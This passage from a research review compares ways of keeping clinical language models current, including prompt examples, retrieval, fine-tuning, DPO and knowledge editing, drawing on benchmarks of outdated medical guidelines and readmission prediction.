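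Plain similarity search often picked misleading examples. A chest CT scan looks much like a chest X-ray, but the two need different kinds of answer. MedICL, the team's own method, first searches for examples with the same type of scan and the same or a neighbouring part of the body. It then checks each example, and finally compares the model's answers across several sets of examples.

The table shows scores on open-ended questions about radiology images. Each score measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer.

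| Example bank | Plain similarity search | MedICL |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the questions | 33.75% | 43.60% |
| Two other datasets | 29.40% | 41.90% |
| Same dataset, 10% of labels wrong | 28.10% | 42.40% |

With no examples, the best version of LLaVA-Med scored just under 30%. A mismatched bank lowered plain search's score by 4.35 points and wrong labels lowered it by 5.65, so in both cases the examples did more harm than good. One wrong label in ten is enough to cause this harm because each prompt contains several examples. With six examples per prompt, the number MedICL uses, nearly half of all prompts would contain at least one wrong label.

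After concept drift, outdated labels can do even more damage than random errors because they cluster around the patients whose diagnosis has changed, as in the threshold example, rather than affecting every patient's prompt a little.

MedICL's check on its examples explains much of its resistance to wrong labels, but the same check might interfere with an update. The model answers each candidate example's question with the other examples in its prompt, and MedICL keeps the candidate only if the model gives the recorded answer a high enough probability. This removes many errors, but after a change in diagnostic rules, the model may give the correct new answers a low probability. A hospital that used such a filter could then discard its most current cases. Park and colleagues did not test this, because their mismatched banks came from other datasets, not other years.

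In their results, versions of LLaVA-Med fine-tuned on the radiology dataset scored 61.5% to 64.8% on the same kind of question, well above MedICL's 43.6%.

### Many examples instead of a few

Newer models accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds or thousands of examples. Including that many is called many-shot prompting, and it would let a hospital show the model a broad sample of recent patients in addition to, or instead of, the closest matches.

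Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, tested the effect of putting labelled examples in the prompt with Meta's Llama models. In their main test, the models sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The accuracy of a model with eight billion weights rose steadily until the prompt contained about 50 to 70 examples per category (3,850 to 5,390 in total), then levelled off. Reordering the examples changed accuracy by 2–3%.

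The best way to choose examples depended on how many the prompt included. Choosing the most similar ones worked well for small prompts, and the best setting used 77 of them. As more were added, similar examples became repetitive and accuracy fell, while randomly chosen examples continued to help. A larger model, with 70 billion weights, did better with few examples but lost some accuracy with the longest prompts.

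For risk prediction, a random sample of recent patients has the further advantage of showing the model how common the outcome is now. Twenty close matches are too few to give more than a rough estimate of this. A prompt could include both a few close matches for the individual patient and a larger random sample for the current overall rate.

The length of clinical notes makes it hard to supply many labelled cases at once. A customer's message to a bank is usually a sentence or two, whereas Jiang and colleagues used up to 512 tokens from each discharge note for their readmission model. At 512 tokens each, 3,850 notes would take up nearly two million tokens. Short summaries of past patients would fit more easily but might leave out important details.

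Upasani and colleagues found that examples helped most with classification and with extracting information from text, where the answers follow a fixed pattern. Examples helped only slightly with translation, which the models could already do. On difficult science questions, accuracy rose with up to about four worked solutions before levelling off and then falling.

### Examples that show how to write

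For some clinical tasks, examples are meant to show the model what a good answer looks like. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, used GPT-4o to write the one-sentence summary that opens an emergency physician's note. It used notes and reports from the patient's last hospital admission. Without examples, the model often confused past events with the current visit.

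The researchers therefore added three earlier cases to each prompt, each with its physician-written summary. They grouped cases by the patient's main complaint, then used embeddings to find those with the most similar discharge summaries.

Twenty-one emergency physicians compared the resulting summaries with those the original physicians had written, without knowing which was which. Across 99 visits, they preferred GPT-4o's version in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. On a five-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 4.18 and the physicians' averaged 3.40. However, the reviewers judged both summaries against the notes that GPT-4o had received, while the original physicians had also met the patients, so a detail learned at the bedside could have looked like an error.

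The comparison shows that the whole system wrote good summaries, but the reviewers did not rate any written without the three examples, so the examples' contribution is unknown. Still, the approach suits changes in documentation. If a hospital adopts a new format for its summaries, it can give the model a few examples of that format on the first day. A physician can then check immediately whether the model has followed it, without waiting for an outcome.

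### Examples compared with changes to the weights

The fairest comparison gives both methods the same task and the same labelled data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *ClinicalBench*, where they tested how well language models predicted length of stay, death in hospital and readmission from the Boston hospital's records. They gave the models each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures and drugs as text. In one set of tests they added examples to the prompt, and in another they fine-tuned the models with LoRA. All the models were from 2024 or earlier.

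Examples in the prompt had inconsistent effects. For length of stay, they raised the macro-F1 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 26% to 52% on the older of two sets of records, and from 16% to 55% on the newer. Meditron, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, improved from 27% to 55% on the older set. But on the same records, examples lowered the larger Meditron's F1 for predicting death from 46% to 27%. A smaller version of Meditron got worse at predicting length of stay, falling from 36% to 14%.

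Fine-tuning clearly improved predictions of length of stay and, to a lesser extent, death. Neither method noticeably helped with readmission. Most of the fine-tuned language models did worse than standard methods for structured data, such as XGBoost, trained on the same cases.

The readmission result differs from that of Jiang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning helped on every task, including readmission. They used the text of discharge notes and hundreds of thousands of labels. Chen and colleagues converted billing codes to text and used only each patient's first visit, so their models had much less to learn from. They also tested on patients from the same years as the training patients, so the experiment does not test which method would hold up better over time.

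Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *ResidencyRL* with a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model's task was to interview a simulated patient by text, make a diagnosis and write a treatment plan. The researchers trained it on about 57,000 simulated cases by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

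They also tested whether putting five complete consultations in the prompt could achieve the same result without changing the weights. One set contained the original model's five highest-scoring attempts, and the other contained five from the top tenth of all attempts during training. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on 200 new cases.

| | No examples | Original model's best attempts | Best attempts during training | Reinforcement learning |
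|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.843 | 0.927 |
| Communication | 0.508 | 0.491 | 0.541 | 0.606 |
| Completeness of questions | 0.401 | 0.358 | 0.521 | 0.622 |

Giving the original model its own best attempts as examples made its results worse. The better examples closed more than half of the gap to reinforcement learning in the completeness of the model's questions, but less than a fifth of the gap in the quality of its treatment plans. They did not improve diagnosis, whereas reinforcement learning raised that score from 0.864 to 0.884. The gains may differ because a model can easily copy the habit of asking about jobs or travel, while the right treatment depends on the individual patient.

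The comparison favoured reinforcement learning in two ways. The program that scored the final test used the same criteria as the one that guided training. The five examples were also the same for every patient, so for a patient with chest pain the model might have seen only consultations about other complaints. Liévin and colleagues did not test a case bank, which would supply consultations about similar patients, so their result is weak evidence against retrieval. It is good evidence that a few fixed examples cannot replace extensive training.

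### Training a model to use examples

A hospital can use both methods, but fine-tuning can make a model worse at using examples. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) observed this in translation in *Contrast Matters*. When a prompt contained an example very similar to the new sentence, ordinary fine-tuned models used it less than the original models did and translated less accurately. If the same happens with clinical models, adding a case bank to a fine-tuned readmission model may help less than expected.

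One remedy is to fine-tune the model on prompts that each contain several labelled cases followed by a new one to answer. The model can then learn the task and how to use labelled cases at the same time.

How developers choose those examples matters. Malu and colleagues trained four open models on translation, database queries and the interpretation of spoken-style commands. When they chose the examples at random, the models learned the task but came to ignore the examples, because these were rarely useful. When they always chose the most similar examples, the models used them well but usually did worse when no close match was available. These models were also more likely to copy an answer from the prompt whether or not it fitted.

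To measure copying, the researchers included a close match to the new input among the examples in the prompt, but shuffled the answers so that every example had the wrong one. A model that relies on similarity should give the answer attached to the close match, while one that copies indiscriminately may give one of the others. Such prompts would not normally occur in use, so the test shows a tendency to copy rather than an error rate.

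Copying the labels of retrieved cases would be dangerous in risk prediction because those cases often share the same outcome. If none of the 20 closest patients returned to hospital, a model that copies would predict a very low risk for the new patient, even if that patient's note described a serious complication. It would also repeat any outdated labels in the bank.

Malu and colleagues found that training on a mixture of examples avoided both problems. Some training prompts contained random examples, some the closest matches, and some one fairly similar example among random ones. In some prompts, the team replaced one example with a reworded copy of the new input and its correct answer. Models trained this way were among the best at every level of similarity.

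None of these tasks was clinical and none changed over time, but a hospital could adapt the method to drift by pairing each training patient with cases from the preceding few months rather than from any year. The readmission rate among the examples would then vary between prompts, and the model could learn to adjust its estimates to that rate. If the examples came from all years, their average rate would be roughly the same in every prompt, and the model could learn to ignore them.

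*TARSE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also combines retrieval with fine-tuning. It retrieves solved medical questions with step-by-step reasoning, then trains the model briefly on them before the model answers a new question. Training restarts from the original weights for each question, so one retrieved case cannot affect later patients. The paper reports consistent gains over standard retrieval on medical examination questions.

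With this method, a hospital could update its model by changing only the bank, but the bank's quality would matter as much as before. Annotators checked 100 of the solved examples and found 88 correct. The bank contains questions with known answers rather than patients with outcomes, so the results do not show whether the method could track a changing risk.

### The missing comparison

The most useful experiment would follow one hospital over several years, adding new cases to a case bank and retraining a model on the same cases as they arrive. None of the studies cited here does this. The Mount Sinai study and *ClinicalBench* compared methods but did not track them over time. Temporal tests such as those at NYU Langone tracked fine-tuned models without a case bank.

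Such an experiment would need at least five systems, all built on the same base model and tested on the same patients each quarter.

| Weights | Case bank |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned once, at the start | None |
| Fine-tuned again every year | None |
| Base model, never changed | Cases from the start only |
| Base model, never changed | New cases added every month |
| Fine-tuned once, at the start | New cases added every month |

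Comparing the third and fourth systems is the most important test of retrieval. Both receive cases from similar patients, but only the fourth receives recent cases. If their accuracy declines at the same rate, retrieval improves accuracy without keeping the model current. If the fourth system's accuracy declines more slowly, the recent cases are responsible. Comparing the first two systems tests retraining in the same way, and the last system shows whether a case bank can keep a fine-tuned model accurate between updates.

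Both methods would have to wait 30 days for readmission labels. The researchers would also need to keep the retriever fixed, or include a version with a retrained one, because they could otherwise mistake the effect of better search for a benefit of newer cases. They should measure calibration as well as AUROC, since a bank of recent cases might correct the overall level of predicted risk without ranking patients more accurately.

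Hospitals with archives of dated records, such as NYU Langone, already have the data for this experiment. They could run it on past patients' records without affecting anyone's care.

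## Experiments in which medical guidance changes

When a guideline changes, a model has to give the new advice and stop accepting the old. In some experiments, models got better at giving the new advice but worse at rejecting the old.

### Endorsing new advice and rejecting old

Wu and colleagues compared retrieval, DPO and a combination of the two on DriftMedQA, a benchmark they built from the same 195 pairs of HIV and diabetes recommendations they used for DPO training. Each pair contains the real advice as of February 2025 and an invented outdated version that differs in one respect.

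| What changes | Pairs | Example of two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | 22 | Adults under 60; adults under 70 |
| Diagnostic threshold | 42 | HbA1c of 6.5%; HbA1c of 7.0% |
| How staff deliver care | 32 | Lifelong monitoring; short-term surveillance |
| Strength of the advice | 53 | "May consider"; "should recommend" |
| Treatment | 46 | Metformin; GLP-1 receptor agonists |

(HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months. Metformin and GLP-1 receptor agonists are both diabetes drugs.)

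A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then wrote 11 clinical scenarios around each version. One is neutral, and each of the others adds a social or psychological complication, such as a patient who arrives with a self-diagnosis. The 195 pairs, with two versions each, give 4,290 scenarios. Half of them use current recommendations, and the model under test should endorse the advice in those and reject it in the other half.

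Wu and colleagues scored responses to current and outdated advice separately, because a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score on the current advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only about 40% of the outdated advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, rejected 80% of the outdated advice, but its two scores averaged no more than 60%, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice.

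GPT-4o had the best average of the seven models, at 65%, while a model that agreed with everything would have scored 50%. Much of the difference between models therefore came from how readily they agreed rather than how well they could tell current advice from outdated advice.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicted itself:

conflict ratio = pairs where the model endorses both versions / pairs where it endorses at least one

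GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice and about 60% of the outdated advice, so it must have endorsed both versions in at least half of the pairs. Larger models were not more consistent. In most categories, Qwen2.5-72B had a higher conflict ratio than the 7-billion-parameter version. A low ratio is not always good, because a model that endorsed all of the outdated advice and none of the current advice would score a perfect zero.

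### Retrieval, DPO and both together

Wu and colleagues tested DPO on only three models, each with seven or eight billion weights. DPO trains a model to prefer the current version of the advice to the outdated one. Retrieval and DPO each raised these models' endorsement of current advice and their average score. But retrieval alone made two of the three, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, worse at rejecting outdated advice and raised their conflict ratios.

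| Conflict ratio | Neither method | Retrieval | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.34 | 0.40 | between 0.10 and 0.34 | 0.10 |

Combining retrieval with DPO gave all three models their best average score and their lowest conflict ratio. For Llama-3-8B, the combination worked better than the methods' separate effects would suggest, since retrieval alone made contradictions much more frequent and DPO alone barely changed their frequency.

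Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario that Ministral-8B got right only when they used both methods. An invented case shows how each method could fail alone. A patient with an HbA1c of 6.7% feels well and has read that diabetes starts at 7.0%, and the doctor proposes to record no diagnosis. The model should reject this plan because the current threshold is 6.5%.

With neither method, the model accepts the plan because it sounds reasonable. With retrieval alone, the prompt also contains the sentence "Diagnose diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5% or above". Because this sentence concerns the same test and disease as the plan, the model could treat it as support without comparing the numbers. With DPO alone, the model has learned to prefer 6.5% to 7.0% when it sees the bare recommendations, but it may not apply this preference when the threshold appears within a description of a healthy-looking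 patient. With both, the prompt contains the right number and the model has been trained to distinguish the two versions, so it rejects the plan.

This explanation is a conjecture. Wu and colleagues suggest that retrieval may fail for a similar reason, because the retrieved text can make a model more likely to agree when the detail that rules out the old advice is not prominent enough. They did not test this, but they found that models handled isolated recommendations much better than the same recommendations inside scenarios.

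### How far the DriftMedQA result applies

The store in this experiment held only current recommendations, and the search usually found the right one. A hospital's store may also contain last year's protocol and conflicting guidelines from several societies. DriftMedQA therefore tests how a model uses the right text once the search has found it, but provides little evidence about whether a search would find that text among older versions.

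DPO also had an advantage because the outdated versions in the test were the same ones the models had learned to reject. A hospital could likewise train a model to reject the old version of a recommendation when a revision is published. But people also misremember advice in ways that no training pair covers, and the test included only the current and outdated versions of each recommendation. The test was also limited to recommendations used in training, so it does not show whether DPO damaged the models' other medical knowledge.

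The invented advice could bias the results in either direction. Real outdated advice appears in years of textbooks and journal articles, and may appear thousands of times in a model's training data. An invented threshold does not, so it should be easier to replace, and DriftMedQA may understate the difficulty of a real update. It may also overstate the difficulty, because endorsing both versions is sometimes reasonable. Metformin and GLP-1 receptor agonists are both standard treatments, and a doctor might reasonably accept both "may consider" and "should recommend" for the same patient. Changes of treatment or strength of recommendation make up 99 of the 195 pairs.

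The experiment is still good evidence that retrieval can make a small model agree with the wrong advice more often, and that training can correct this. It does not settle whether much stronger models need the training, but later tests with real guidelines help to answer that.

### Medical conclusions that really changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used real changes from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence and updates many of them. For example, a 2014 Cochrane review concluded that probiotics prevent a severe bowel disease in premature babies, but the 2023 update judged the evidence too weak and called for more trials. When the researchers asked Mistral 24B about this, it answered that probiotics can help and cited the 2014 review.

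The MedRevQA dataset has 16,501 questions drawn from Cochrane abstracts published between 2000 and January 2024. Each question is labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A language model wrote the questions and labels, and in a sample of 100, two human annotators found 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict changed for 512 of them. Those 512 questions form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked each of its labels.

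Vladika and colleagues had eight models answer the MedChangeQA questions from memory, then scored the answers against both the latest verdicts and the previous ones. Six of the models matched the previous verdicts slightly better, and the researchers conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge.

The scores support this only weakly. Macro-F1 against the latest verdicts ranged from 26% to 35%, and random guessing among three answers would score about 33%. A model could also appear out of date merely because it was cautious. "Not enough information" was the old verdict for 46% of the questions but the latest verdict for only 31%, so a model that always gave this answer would match the old verdicts more often.

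In the larger dataset, which gives better evidence, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran to about 2023. Vladika and colleagues found a likely reason in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish their data. Titles of older reviews appeared there more often, because other writers had more time to cite and discuss them. A model can therefore learn an outdated finding more strongly than the one that replaced it, even when its training data includes both. The comparison does not rule out that newer reviews also address harder questions.

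In a simple test of retrieval on MedChangeQA, the researchers gave the models the first abstract that a PubMed search returned for each question. Macro-F1 rose by 3 to 16 points for all five models, but none exceeded 43%. The first result was not necessarily the latest review, so the remaining errors could come from the search as well as from the models.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 721 differences between successive versions of real guidelines. They turned each difference into a multiple-choice question whose options included the current advice, the earlier advice and two plausible alternatives. Answering from memory, GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the earlier advice 15% of the time. Accuracy again fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date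 the training data ended.

The researchers then connected two models to ToolUniverse and Biomni, systems that search the medical literature. The table gives accuracy on questions about current guidelines.

| | No search | ToolUniverse | Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

The gains were small, and two of the four combinations did worse than memory alone. In one failure that Guan, Jin and colleagues examined, the search found the right guideline, but a general web search added other documents and the model answered wrongly. They attribute the error to conflict between the sources, though one case cannot show how common this is. The result shows that open-ended search is a much less reliable way to update a model than the clean store in DriftMedQA.

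### Facts with dates

Doctors sometimes need to know what earlier guidelines recommended, for example when reviewing treatment a patient received in 2008. When Guan, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5 about the earlier guideline instead of the current one, its accuracy fell from 80% to 38%, and ToolUniverse raised it only to 52%.

*RAG or Learning?*, the study by Liu and colleagues that combined similarity with dates in its search score, tests this ability more fully, though it is not a clinical study. Its 513 dated facts run from January 2024 to October 2025 and come from ten fields, mostly outside health, such as company leadership, sport and economic policy. Some questions require one dated fact, while others require several dates or several sources. Other questions cover events before 2024 or general knowledge, to check whether an update has damaged the model's existing knowledge.

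The comparison includes knowledge editing, which replaces a particular fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, by changing selected weights rather than training the model on a large dataset. ROME edits one fact at a time, MEMIT edits many together, and WISE keeps the edits in a separate memory. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights.

| Method | One date | Several dates | Several sources | Before 2024 | General knowledge |
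|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 11.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 46.0% | 45.5% |
| ROME | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 44.9% |
| MEMIT | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 25.2% | 42.6% |
| WISE | 11.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 46.9% | 46.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 71.2% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| Plain retrieval | 80.3% | 39.9% | 17.0% | 10.8% | 45.4% |
| Chronos | 92.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 50.5% | 50.6% |

Knowledge editing failed almost completely. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the world's richest person changed several times in 2024. After WISE applied the edits in turn, each replacing the last, the model named Elon Musk for all five dates tested, which was right for only two. Replacement would be acceptable for a hospital that wants only the latest recommendation, but the edited models also did badly on simple questions about a single date.

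LoRA fine-tuning taught the model most of the individual facts but not how to combine them. It also caused modest catastrophic forgetting, with scores falling about 11 points on older events and 5 on general knowledge. The comparison did not include replay, which might have reduced the forgetting.

Chronos, Liu and colleagues' own retrieval method, identifies the people or organisations in a question and the period it refers to, then runs the date-weighted search. It arranges the results on a timeline, prompts the model for what it learned about the period in training, and fills any remaining gaps with another search or with facts from the model's training. It then gives the model one timeline of all the events and one for each person or organisation. In the GPT-4o version, removing the date weighting lowered accuracy by 4 points on questions about one date and by 12 points on questions that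 needed several sources, so the timelines and extra searches also contribute to accuracy.

Plain retrieval's poor score on events before 2024 largely reflects the experimental design. The prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts, and the store contained nothing from before 2024. Chronos also lets the model use its memory, and without that step the GPT-4o version fell from 64% to 6% on these questions. The store also contained the answers to all the single-date questions, because the researchers wrote those questions from the stored facts. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a hospital could expect with its own documents.

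Law offers a cleaner parallel to guidelines, since every amendment has an official starting date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote questions about German statutes that had changed, and legal experts checked them. For amendments made after its training data ended, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion in 40% of cases from memory, 47% with web search and 83% with a store that offered only the provisions in force on the date of the case. When the correct answer depended on an older version of the law, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35% from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with the dated store. (The instructions encouraged models to decline if they lacked information, which lowered some of the scores from memory.)

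Removing the date filter substantially reduced accuracy on a subset of the questions, while two ways of choosing legal provisions within the right period gave similar results. This supports filtering a guideline store strictly by date before refining the search in other ways. Medical guidelines are less consistent than statutes, however, because two medical societies can give different advice at the same time.

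### When the prompt and the weights disagree

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of knowledge conflict, and the change in glucose targets for intensive care could cause all of them. The prompt may give the current limit while the model's weights favour the old range. A search may return two documents that give different targets. The weights may also hold both targets, learned from papers of different years, so that the answer depends on how someone phrases the question.

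Adding a date to the prompt can help when a model has learned both the older and the newer answer. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports tests of four open-weight models on facts for which the model could produce the newer answer but preferred the older one. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases. This is easy to try, but it cannot supply a recommendation that the model never learned.

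Studies of how models respond when the prompt conflicts with what they learned in training have seemed to contradict each other. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, compares a 2021 study, in which models ignored the supplied passage about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which they followed it about 96% of the time. The 2021 researchers had swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text still pointed to the original answer, while the 2024 study used false passages that were fluent and consistent.

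Jeripity Venkata then tested five recent models on 450 general facts, such as who directed a film. A single false sentence before the question changed almost every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models answered first and then saw the false sentence, these figures fell to 85% and 84%. Well-known facts were harder to override. In this second set-up, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 85% of the obscure facts but only 54% of the most popular ones.

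In a hospital, a current guideline that appears alone in the prompt will probably override the model's memory, but so will an outdated protocol that someone forgot to remove from the store. Jeripity Venkata's facts were mostly stable. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that context was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Revised medical advice is often both, so the figures of 98% and 99% may be too high for guidelines.

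Earlier answers also matter in hospitals, where a model's output may enter the record it is given next time. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave Qwen3-8B the same intensive care data with different earlier estimates of the patient's risk of needing a ventilator. Changing the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points on average. Prompts that told the model to put the evidence first, or not to anchor on the earlier figure, did not solve the problem. If a hospital updates its model but leaves the old model's estimates in the prompt, they could still influence the new model's estimates.

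### Real guideline revisions and recent models

ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 changes between versions of real guidelines, is the most thorough test of whether models apply a revision they can see. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the earlier recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, as a search might. Another model, GPT-5, then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically relevant part of the revision.

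| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B (a medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, almost always detected that the advice had changed. But even when given the right evidence, its answer was incomplete in about one case in five and clinically wrong in about one in twelve. Larger models of the same family usually gave better answers, but the gap between detecting a change and fully including it in the answer did not shrink by a statistically significant amount.

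Qwen3-4B's answers were incomplete (41.5%) far more often than they kept outdated content (5.9%). Common faults included leaving out a condition, stating the advice too strongly or too weakly, and applying it to the wrong patients. Longer recommendations were harder to include in full. Outdated content remained most often when a revision changed the strength of the advice (10.7%) or widened the group of patients it covered (10.6%), and least often when the guideline added something new (3.0%). This fits the concern about DriftMedQA's near-identical pairs, since old and new versions that differ in one detail are easy to blend.

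Telling a model to prioritize revised evidence can help it drop old advice without helping it state the new advice in full. With this instruction, Qwen3-4B's outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% and its clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of complete answers was 58.5% before and 59.3% after, a difference within the range of chance.

Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 300 answers, chosen to contain more failures than usual, and judged 144 incomplete. Of these, 61 were clinically incorrect, and the other 83 left something out but were still acceptable. When a second automated judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rescored Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap between recognition and full inclusion was 31 points, compared with 32 when GPT-5 was the judge.

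ChronoEvo shows that even a strong recent model does not always apply a current guideline correctly when it has the text, a question DriftMedQA left open. But Zeng, Zhan and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on the revisions. These studies therefore do not test whether training would help strong models use real guidelines, as DPO helped small models with invented ones.

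## Head-to-head comparisons on fixed clinical tasks

Most direct comparisons of fine-tuning and retrieval use a fixed task, in which neither the questions nor the right answers change. These comparisons can help a hospital choose a method to start with, but they are much less useful for predicting which one will keep a model accurate.

### The pattern across 35 studies

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 clinical studies published between 2024 and 2026. Seventeen used retrieval, seven used fine-tuning and 11 combined several methods. The studies differed too much to pool their results, so the review describes a pattern in which fine-tuning worked best for narrow classification tasks, retrieval for questions that a guideline answers, and hybrid systems for complex tasks.

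Fine-tuning sometimes needed few labelled examples. GPT-3 fine-tuned on 350 visits to rural clinics suggested diagnoses for children about as accurately as paediatricians did (87.3% against 91.3%). GPT-4o fine-tuned on 20 electrocardiograms detected weak pumping of the heart with 79.9% accuracy, which was better than the average clinician but worse than a network built for the task (89.1%).

Retrieval helped most when it drew on a short, authoritative source. With retrieval from the European guideline on heart attacks and related emergencies, GPT-4o's accuracy on guideline questions rose from 71.1% to 92.1%, and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%. Another system, which searched 239 pages of guidelines on prostate cancer blood tests, matched the recommendations 95.5% of the time, compared with 74.1% for junior doctors, even though they could look things up.

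In other comparisons, however, models with retrieval did worse than models without it. On 2,000 cases from the Boston hospital's records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate without retrieval than with retrieval from 30 million research abstracts. In a German study of emergency care, retrieval introduced formal errors into 23% of answers, and physicians found a model without it more useful. Retrieval also lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on sleep medicine by 7.1%. The researchers reversed this loss by splitting the source text along its table of contents and adding a keyword search.

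Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, gained little or nothing from retrieval on questions about radiotherapy for cancer. Patel and colleagues suggest that reasoning can partly replace retrieved text. But DeepSeek R1, one of those models, gained almost 16 points from the heart guideline. A likely explanation is that a strong model can work out an answer from general medical knowledge, but not the exact wording of a recommendation it never learned properly. If so, retrieval will stay useful to strong models for recent guidelines and local protocols.

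The pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects which method each team chose for its task. A team that tests only retrieval on guideline questions cannot show that fine-tuning would have done worse. The hybrid group is loosely defined too. Patel and colleagues describe two of the group's most accurate systems, which diagnose stroke and a bone disease of the jaw, without mentioning retrieval, and they describe a liver cancer assistant without mentioning fine-tuning. The success of these systems is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning and retrieval work well together.

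The reviewers judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias, nine at unclear risk and only one at low risk. Most teams tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data, and many did not check calibration.

### Both methods on the same questions

A fair comparison gives both methods the same base model, the same information and the same test. Prabha and colleagues came close in a study of advice for patients recovering from surgery. They tested four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash: the unmodified model, a fine-tuned one, one with retrieval and a hybrid. The training answers and the retrieval store came from the same patient education materials, but only the store contained the full text.

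Three clinical experts marked each answer right or wrong without knowing which version had written it, and the majority decided. Of the 150 test questions, 100 were routine, 20 described emergencies, and 30 had nothing to do with surgery, for which the right response was to decline.

| Correct responses | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and emergency questions (120) | 85.0% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
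| Off-topic questions (30) | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All questions (150) | 68.0% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 97.3% |

The overall scores exaggerate the benefit of both methods. The three adapted versions had instructions to decline off-topic questions, while the unmodified model received only the question. Fine-tuning produced 37 more correct responses than the unmodified model, but 30 of those were refusals, which a sentence in the prompt might have produced without fine-tuning. In the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed, small changes to the prompt routinely shifted accuracy by 5 to 15 points.

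Of the 120 medical questions, fine-tuning answered 109 correctly and retrieval answered 110. The hybrid got 116 right and was the only version significantly better than the unmodified model, but its lead over either method alone could be due to chance. When Prabha and colleagues looked separately at the 93 questions on which all three experts agreed about every version, the adapted versions scored between 94.6% and 97.8%, again with no significant differences. A test this small could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

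The experts may also have guessed which answers came from the unmodified model, because its answers averaged 562 words, while those of the other versions averaged 105 to 145.

Retrieval did clearly better than fine-tuning in a comparison of five open models with up to nine billion weights. In *Medical LLMs*, Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each model with LoRA in a single pass through MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 medical questions and answers from sources such as the US National Institutes of Health. They used the same collection as the retrieval store. They then compared the models' answers to 75 questions with reference answers, using 14 automatic scores and no clinician review. The scores included BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference.

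| BLEU score | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.036 | 0.111 | 0.136 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.048 | 0.123 | 0.104 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.089 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.042 |

By this score, retrieval beat fine-tuning for every model, and adding fine-tuning to retrieval helped only Phi. The other scores were less uniform. Llama did significantly better with retrieval on all 14, but for Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, some differences were not significant, and each model had one significant difference that favoured fine-tuning.

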